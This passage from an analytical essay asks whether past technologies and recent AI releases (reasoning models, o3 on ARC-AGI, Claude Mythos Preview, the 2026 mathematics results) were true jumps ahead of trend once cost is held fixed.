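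The cost data are weak. The estimate that making one more bomb cost about $25 million at the time comes from an anecdote about a bomber pilot's answer to an admiral. The figures for conventional explosives cover only the material, while those for the atomic bomb cover the whole weapon. AI Impacts also found too few earlier prices to establish a trend, so it couldn't calculate a discontinuity in cost. The evidence makes a huge improvement in cost in 1945 unlikely but doesn't rule out a moderate one.

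Energy per dollar may also fail to measure what the bombs were for. Grace (2015), in *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?*, generally expects progress to be smoother on measures people care about, but suggests the bomb may be an exception. One plane could deliver an atomic bomb with the energy of 20,000 tons of TNT. Delivering the same energy in ordinary bombs would take 2,000 flights if each plane carried ten tons, and planes and crews cost much more than the bombs they drop. The cost of delivering a given amount of destruction may therefore have fallen abruptly.

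An expensive advance can still move the frontier. The atomic bomb cost more than TNT, so it didn't dominate TNT on a chart of energy per weight against cost. But it was a new point on the frontier, because nothing available before 1945 came close to its energy per weight at any price. By contrast, a rich enough customer could probably have ordered the *Great Eastern* some years earlier.

Grace (2015) traces the jump to physics in a second article, *What's up with nuclear weapons?*. Nuclear reactions release about a hundred thousand times more energy per unit of weight than chemical ones. A chain reaction also needs a minimum amount of material, so engineers couldn't easily start with a weak nuclear bomb and improve it gradually. A reader objected that weak nuclear weapons are possible, and the United States later built one with the power of only ten tons of TNT. The energy gap is therefore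 a firmer explanation for the jump than the minimum amount of material.

### A frontier has many slices

A frontier gives a measure of progress for every budget and every target score, so someone who wants to announce a jump can search until they find one. If each of 20 independent measures had a 5% chance of showing an apparent jump when nothing unusual had happened, the chance of finding at least one would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Measures from the same frontier tend to move together, which lowers this chance, but it is still higher than for a single measure.

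It is just as easy to look for a measure that makes a jump seem small. The Eiffel Tower was about 10,000 years ahead of trend among the tallest structures ever built, but only 54 years ahead among the tallest freestanding structures still in existence. Someone who wanted to deny that a jump had happened could look for an even smoother measure. Grace sees a legitimate use for smooth measures, because they are easier to forecast. But they are a poor guide to how surprised people will be if something they care about jumps.

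Choosing the slices before the release removes most of this freedom. AI Impacts also excludes contrived measures, such as one grocery shop's deliveries of seltzer to one street. Another safeguard is to report an average over the whole range of budgets. In the example with four events, the average best score over budgets from $0.10 to $1,000 changes as follows, with every tenfold range counting equally.

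| Event | Rise in the average | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|
| The trend continues | 2.5 points | 0 |
| A release spends 100 times more | 2.5 points | 0 |
| A cheap model leaps ahead | 6.3 points | 0.4 |
| A new method helps at every budget | 22.5 points | 2 |

Only the new method should be called a jump of the whole frontier. The cheap model is 1.75 years ahead at ten cents per task but less than five months ahead on average. Both figures are useful, and the first shows that a firm with ten cents to spend per task has gained a great deal.

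### Jumps that matter to whoever can pay

Adjusting for cost can hide an advance that changes the world. If someone needs a result only once, such as a mathematical proof or a drug design, $1,000 or even $1 million may be a small price. The first atomic bombs mattered enormously, regardless of their cost per ton of TNT equivalent. An analyst who reported only that the best score achievable for $10 was on trend would leave out what the richest users could now do.

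This is a good reason to report the record and its cost as well, but the record still doesn't measure the frontier. In the example, a customer with $1,000 per task could have got 70% at the start by giving an existing model a larger budget. For that customer, the release added only 2.5 points, although the record rose by 22.5. Most of that rise came from somebody choosing to spend more. It would have been a jump in what was available only if the older models couldn't have made use of the extra money.

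The distinction also affects forecasts. Repeating the jump through spending would require another hundredfold increase, to $100,000 per task, which few buyers could afford. If the frontier keeps rising by 10 points a year, the best score for $10 per task will reach 72.5% two years after the release. So a record that is two years ahead because of spending shows what ordinary buyers will have in two years if the trend continues.

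## Testing recent AI releases for jumps

Since late 2024, commentators have described several AI releases as breaks with the past. For each release, this section estimates how far ahead of trend the headline number was and how far ahead the best result at a fixed cost was, then identifies the missing data that would settle whether it was a jump. Most of the leads are in months because the trends are only a few years old.

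### Reasoning models and a steeper trend

OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. According to Epoch AI, the record on its capabilities index has risen by 14 points a year since then, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning.

The change was partly a jump and partly a faster rate of improvement. When o1-mini came out, the trend line of the older models was at 132.6, and o1-mini scored 136.6. At the old rate of about 6.4 points a year, a four-point gain takes almost eight months. The full o1, released in December, was 8.4 points above the old line, or about 16 months ahead. Epoch would expect 90% of new record holders on the old trend to score within a range that included o1-mini but not o1, so o1-mini's lead alone is weak evidence of a change.

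The slope matters more as time passes, because each year at the new rate brings 14.2/6.4 = 2.2 years of progress at the old one. The lead over the old line therefore grows by 1.2 years every year. By June 2026, when Claude Fable 5 set the last record in Epoch's data, the lead was almost three years. It had built up over 13 records rather than coming from any single release.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether the change was real by fitting eight kinds of curve to four measures and checking how well each curve predicted later results. Progress had sped up on three of the measures: the index, METR's time horizons and a combined mathematics score. Two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, predicted best. Several steadily accelerating curves also did well, so the data don't establish whether progress sped up once or is still speeding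 up.

Nobody knows how much of this speed-up happened at a fixed cost, because the index doesn't account for cost. Developers began spending more on inference in the same few months as they stepped up reinforcement learning and taught models to write out their reasoning. The fourth measure, WeirdML V2, gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, though it doesn't limit spending. A single straight line fitted those results best, with no acceleration. This is a hint that the speed-up came from letting models do more work per task. But Epoch suggests that developers may not have trained models for such an unusual set-up. Epoch also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change.

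The price regressions described earlier allow a rough guess at how fast the index would rise at constant price. Holding price constant left about half of the yearly gain on GPQA-Diamond and about 85% of the gain on AIME. The index would rise about 7 points a year if it behaved like GPQA-Diamond, or about 12 if it behaved like AIME. The lower figure is barely above the old rate, although rising spending may have contributed to the old rate too. Measuring this properly would require running GPT-4o and other models of its time with budgets as large as o1's.

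### OpenAI's o3 on ARC-AGI

The ARC-AGI-1 puzzles are easy for most people but for years were very hard for language models. Scores took four years to rise from 0% with GPT-3 to 5% with GPT-4o, according to *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) by ARC Prize, which runs the test. In December 2024, ARC Prize tested a preview of o3 at two settings.

| Setting | Samples per task | Tokens per task | Cost per task | Score |
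|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 6 | 335,000 | $27 | 75.7% |
| Higher | 1,024 | 57 million | $4,560 | 87.5% |

The costs are estimates, because OpenAI never sold this version. The first estimate for the higher setting was about $3,000 per task. In March 2025, ARC Prize raised it to possibly $30,000, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 model might be costlier to run than originally estimated*. In December 2025, it cut the estimate to $4,560. These changes came from the assumed price per token, since the number of tokens stayed the same. *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB* (Willison, 2024) records an early cost of $6,677 for a run of 111 million tokens, or about $60 per million. ARC Prize later used o1-pro's price of about $600 per million, and then o3-pro's price of $80 per million.

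Scores rose by 1.25 points a year on a straight line through the GPT results, which puts o3's lower setting about 56 years ahead of trend. This figure deserves little weight because a straight line fits scores near zero poorly and GPT models are only one possible comparison. ARC Prize notes that basic brute-force search could reach up to 50%, and that a large combination of cheap contest entries had scored 81% on a separate private set of puzzles. Compared with all software, o3's lower setting may therefore not have been a record. The contest programs were specialised, but o3 had also trained on three-quarters of the public training puzzles.

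Extra spending probably explains little of the gap between GPT-4o and o3. Within o3, using 172 times as much computation added 11.8 points, or 5.3 points for each tenfold increase. If GPT-4o cost a thousandth as much per task as o3's lower setting, three tenfold increases at that rate would account for only 16 of the 71 points between them. This estimate is rough because scores could rise faster with spending at low budgets. ARC Prize was confident that nobody could have got these results by giving GPT-4 more computation, but it reported no run of GPT-4 at $27 per task. Some of the 71-point gain also came with o1, which had already scored far higher than GPT-4o.

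So 75.7% was probably a real jump for a budget of $27, and the last 11.8 points came from moving along o3's own curve. Neither result was available to buyers at first, because the o3 that OpenAI put on sale in April 2025 was a different version. The Decoder reports that this version scored 41% at low effort and 53% at medium effort. People could solve the puzzles for about $5 each.

The price of matching the preview's score soon fell sharply. *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025) reports that Gemini 3 Pro scored 75% for $0.49 per task, about 54 times less than o3's lower setting cost eleven months earlier. The addendum puts o3 at $200 per task, in line with o1-pro's price, which would make the drop 400-fold. By July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol scored over 90% at a cost per task that Alberto calls negligible in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*.

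### GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

Scores on ARC-AGI-3, a later test in which models have to work out the rules of unfamiliar games, rose even more in 2026, and this time the cost hardly changed.

| Model | Score | Logit | Cost of the whole test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | −5.4 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | −2.5 | almost $20,000 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 0.5 | $26,098 |

Astra scored 55 percentage points higher than Sol and cost roughly 30% more, so higher spending probably doesn't explain the gain. Whether Astra was ahead of trend depends on the scale. Its gain was more than seven times Sol's gain over GPT-5.5 in percentage points, but both models gained 3.0 logits, which would mean Astra continued a very steep trend. Two steps are too few to show which scale better describes progress on this test.

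The program around the model also had a large effect on scores. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 99.9%, for about $19,000, when it could keep its hidden reasoning between requests and condense long histories. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* found that the same two changes raised Sol from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games. Comparing Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9% therefore overstates how much the model improved, because part of the gain came from the new set-up.

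### How far ahead was Claude Mythos Preview?

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but, because of its hacking ability, gave it only to selected partners in a defensive security programme called Project Glasswing. Estimates of its lead over the trend range from under a month to seven months.

| Source of the estimate | Ability | Compared with | Months ahead | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
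| Anthropic's version of the Epoch index | general | Anthropic's models | 5–7 | – |
| Epoch AI's cyber index | hacking | all companies' models | 7 | 3 to 13 |
| *How good is Mythos?*, pooled tests | hacking | all companies' models | 0.75 | 90th percentile 2.6 |
| *How good is Mythos?*, estimated Epoch index | general | all companies' models | 1–2 | −1 to 4.5 |

The cyber index comes from Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). The last two rows come from *How good is Mythos?*, an analysis written about four weeks after the announcement. So does the figure of five to seven months, which was read off Anthropic's chart.

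The two estimates for hacking differ mainly because they use different benchmarks. *How good is Mythos?* relied on the tests available in early May. Its strongest evidence against a large jump was CyberGym, which tests whether a model can crash a program using a known flaw. Mythos Preview scored 83.1% and GPT-5.5, released on 23 April, scored 81.8%. Epoch AI thinks the best models had nearly reached the highest achievable score, partly because some of the benchmark's descriptions are too vague to identify the right flaw. Near such a ceiling, a large difference in ability can produce only a small difference in scores. The gap between the two models would be 0.09 logits if the highest achievable score were 100%, but 0.91 logits if it were 84%.

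Epoch's index combines about fifteen benchmarks. Much of Mythos Preview's lead came from ExploitBench and ExploitGym, newer tests of whether a model can turn a known flaw into a working attack. Scores on these tests still had room to rise, so they could show a difference that CyberGym couldn't.

Faulty benchmarks can also exaggerate a jump. Mythos Preview's largest lead, ten months, was on SWE-bench Verified, where it scored 93.9%. OpenAI had found that at least 16.4% of the problems there were faulty, which suggests that a model could fairly score no more than about 83.6%. Mythos Preview must therefore have passed well over half of the faulty problems, possibly because it had memorised answers. On SWE-bench Pro, which has fewer known faults, its lead was about three months.

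Some of the disagreement arises because the results come from two versions of Mythos Preview. Epoch distinguishes an early checkpoint from the stronger version that partners received in April. Microsoft's published result on CTI-REALM, a cyber defence test included in *How good is Mythos?*, came from the early checkpoint. *How good is Mythos?* also noted that no model had completed Cooling Tower, AISI's harder simulated network. The April version later completed it in 3 of 10 attempts, while every other model that AISI tested failed all ten.

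For general ability, the comparison group explains most of the difference. Anthropic's chart shows only Anthropic's models, which had usually trailed OpenAI's on the Epoch index. Epoch AI lists 13 reasoning models that set a record on the index, and only one of them, Claude Fable 5, is from Anthropic. When Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026, it scored 155.0, while the trend across all companies was at 157.1, which put Opus almost two months behind. If Anthropic's next model moves slightly ahead of that trend, it looks like a leap on a chart of Anthropic's models, even if it would be an ordinary record on a chart that included every company. *How good is Mythos?* estimated Mythos's score at 160 to 161.5, well inside the range of about 157 to 164 that Epoch's trend implies for a new record holder at that date.

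A frontier includes every company's models, so only the common trend across companies can show whether the frontier jumped. Mowshowitz argues in *Claude Mythos #3* that Mythos Preview should instead be compared with Anthropic's earlier models, because whatever made them do badly on the index should have held it back too, so its catching up is a break in the trend. That is a good argument about what to expect from Anthropic's next model, and the company's scores have risen about twice as fast since October 2025.

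The measured lead also depends on which release date is used. *How good is Mythos?* dates other models by when the public could use them, but has to date Mythos Preview by its announcement. Using a later public release date would shorten the lead by the length of the delay. With a two-month delay, a seven-month lead would become five months, and a 0.75-month lead would become a 1.25-month lag.

Price is the largest gap in the evidence. In the results available in May, GPT-5.5 nearly tied with Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, the simulated company network, when both used the same number of tokens. But the money that bought 100 million tokens from Mythos Preview would have bought 400 to 500 million from GPT-5.5, so *How good is Mythos?* suggests that GPT-5.5 might do much better on a fixed budget. The price per token can also mislead. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, Mowshowitz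 reports that Mythos Preview used 4.9 times fewer tokens than Opus 4.6, but each token cost five times as much. The two models therefore cost about the same to run, and Mythos Preview scored 86.9% against 83.7%, a modest gain at a fixed cost on a test with little room left for improvement.

### The case for a real jump

GPT-5.5 came out 16 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so its performance doesn't show that Mythos Preview was unremarkable when it was announced. Both companies may have made jumps in capability at about the same time. Epoch estimates that GPT-5.5 is three months ahead of trend on its cyber index, with a range of one to five months.

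The evidence is strongest for writing attacks. Even the low end of Epoch's range puts Mythos Preview three months ahead. Anthropic found that it could often run arbitrary code on a target, which earlier models could rarely do. On CyScenarioBench, a set of complete attack scenarios, it succeeded in 29.2% of runs, compared with 16.6% for Claude Opus 4.8, a model seven weeks newer. We would not expect the lead to appear on fresh benchmarks if it came only from exhausted or faulty ones.

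Scott Alexander, whom Mowshowitz quotes, observes that anyone can make steady progress look sudden by counting only the tasks above a certain difficulty. On The Last Ones, for example, Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, but Opus 4.6 had already completed 28 in its best attempt. Mowshowitz replies that the tasks above a threshold are sometimes the ones that matter. An attacker who completes 28 steps may get nothing, so the last four can be worth more than all the others. The effect on security can therefore be sudden even if the change in ability is gradual.

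The evidence for a jump is weaker for finding flaws than for exploiting them. Across 21 organisations, the number of serious flaws on public record was 2.42 times its 2025 level in April and 3.62 times in May. But Project Glasswing also came with up to $100 million in credits for using Mythos Preview, so the organisations may have spent more on searching. If they spent ten times as much as before and found 3.6 times as many flaws, each flaw cost 2.8 times as much to find. Nobody has published the spending, so the rise in flaws doesn't show that Mythos Preview was better at finding them.

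In at least one case, older tools had already found many of the flaws. The maintainers of curl, a heavily checked piece of software, had used several AI scanners before Mythos Preview, which found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch still sees a practical gain, because the model's skill at writing attacks helps it confirm which flaws are real, and that saves human time. A full account of cost would include that time as well as tokens.

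On this evidence, Mythos Preview was probably several months ahead at writing attacks and a month or two ahead in general. Mowshowitz attributes much of the gain to Anthropic working out how to train a larger model than Opus. A larger model usually costs more to run, so some of the lead may be movement along the frontier. To measure that part, an evaluator would have to run Opus 4.6, GPT-5.5 and the April version of Mythos Preview on ExploitBench or ExploitGym, each on the same dollar budget.

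### The mathematics results of autumn 2026

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, September 2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours. A month later, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch (October 2026). *New Math from OpenAI* (Mowshowitz, October 2026) adds that the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each.

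Neither result can be compared with an earlier headline trend, because no AI system had solved a Millennium problem before and nobody had given earlier models the same 4,000 problems. OpenAI hasn't published the costs, but we can narrow them down a little with simple arithmetic.

If all the agents ran the whole time, the Navier–Stokes work took 880,000 agent-hours, or about a century for one agent. It would have cost $880,000 at $1 per agent-hour and $88 million at $100. The manuscripts would have cost $40,000 in total at $10 per problem and $4 million at $1,000 per problem, or about $110 to $10,800 for each of the 372 problems with results. These rates are guesses, but under them the lowest estimate for Navier–Stokes is still about 80 times the highest estimate per manuscript result.

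With a single prompt, people did little to steer the work on each problem, so the manuscripts are good evidence of progress at a fixed amount of human effort. They are much weaker evidence of progress at a fixed amount of computation, because one prompt can start days of reasoning or thousands of agents.

The manuscripts are still better evidence about the frontier as a whole than the Navier–Stokes proof is. The model made progress on about 9% of a long list of problems, so the result doesn't depend on one lucky choice. OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts over a sign error, and about 45% came with proofs that a computer can check (Xena Project, November 2026). The Navier–Stokes proof shows what a very large effort could achieve, but not whether a year-old model could have done the same with 10,000 agents or whether the new one needed that many.

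The human contribution to that proof is also in dispute. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of Buckmaster's unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, while OpenAI denies having seen that work. If an important idea did come from outside, the cost of the 88-hour run understates the cost of the result. In November, Buckmaster and Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof of a version without the external force that OpenAI's solution uses. So a small team of experts working with AI could also reach results of this kind, but the cost is again unknown.

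Two experiments would separate the effect of better models from the effect of bigger budgets. OpenAI could give an older model the same 4,000 problems with the same token limit, and repeat the Navier–Stokes search with 100 or 1,000 agents. The second would be hard to do fairly now, because newer models may have learned the published proof.

### Jumps in price alone

Prices can also fall suddenly without a jump in the record. The clearest example is the fall, described earlier, for models scoring 40% to 60% on GPQA-Diamond. Gundlach and colleagues suspected that competition caused it, but only the companies' own costs could show how much of it was technical. Their trend line fitted this band too poorly to convert the fall into years.

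In a more recent example from July 2026, Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5.6 benchmarks across Intelligence, Speed and Cost* (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol scored one point below Claude Fable 5 on its index of general ability, at about a third of the cost. Fable 5 had come out exactly one month earlier. If the price of a given score falls fivefold to tenfold a year, a threefold fall should take six to eight months, so Sol was about five to seven months ahead of trend on price. Its lead matches Mythos Preview's on Anthropic's index, but on a chart of record scores Sol would fall just short of the record.

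The comparison somewhat overstates Sol's lead. Sol scored slightly lower, and prices tend to fall fastest just after a model first reaches a new level. If prices fall 31-fold a year, the rate Gundlach and colleagues found for the highest GPQA-Diamond scores, Sol's lead shrinks to about three months.

### The cases compared

| Case | Lead on the headline number | Lead at a fixed cost | Main missing data |
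|---|---|---|---|
| First reasoning models, 2024 | 8 months for o1-mini, 16 for o1, then growing | unknown | older models with larger budgets |
| o3 preview on ARC-AGI-1, 2024 | about 56 years on a straight line, which fits badly | probably large at $27 per task | GPT-4o and o1 at $27 per task |
| GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, 2026 | large in points, none in logits | similar, since cost rose by only about 30% | a longer series of scores |
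| Mythos Preview, general ability | 5–7 months against Anthropic's models, 1–2 against all | unknown | scores at equal cost on more tests |
| Mythos Preview, hacking | 0.75 to 7 months | unknown | attack-writing tests at equal cost |
| Navier–Stokes proof, 2026 | undefined, as a first | unknown | the cost, and runs with fewer agents |
| 722 manuscripts, 2026 | undefined, as a first | unknown | the cost, and older models on the same problems |
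| GPQA-Diamond scores of 40–60% | none | sudden fall in price, size uncertain | companies' margins |
| GPT-5.6 Sol against Claude Fable 5, 2026 | none | about 3–7 months on price | a longer series of prices at this level |
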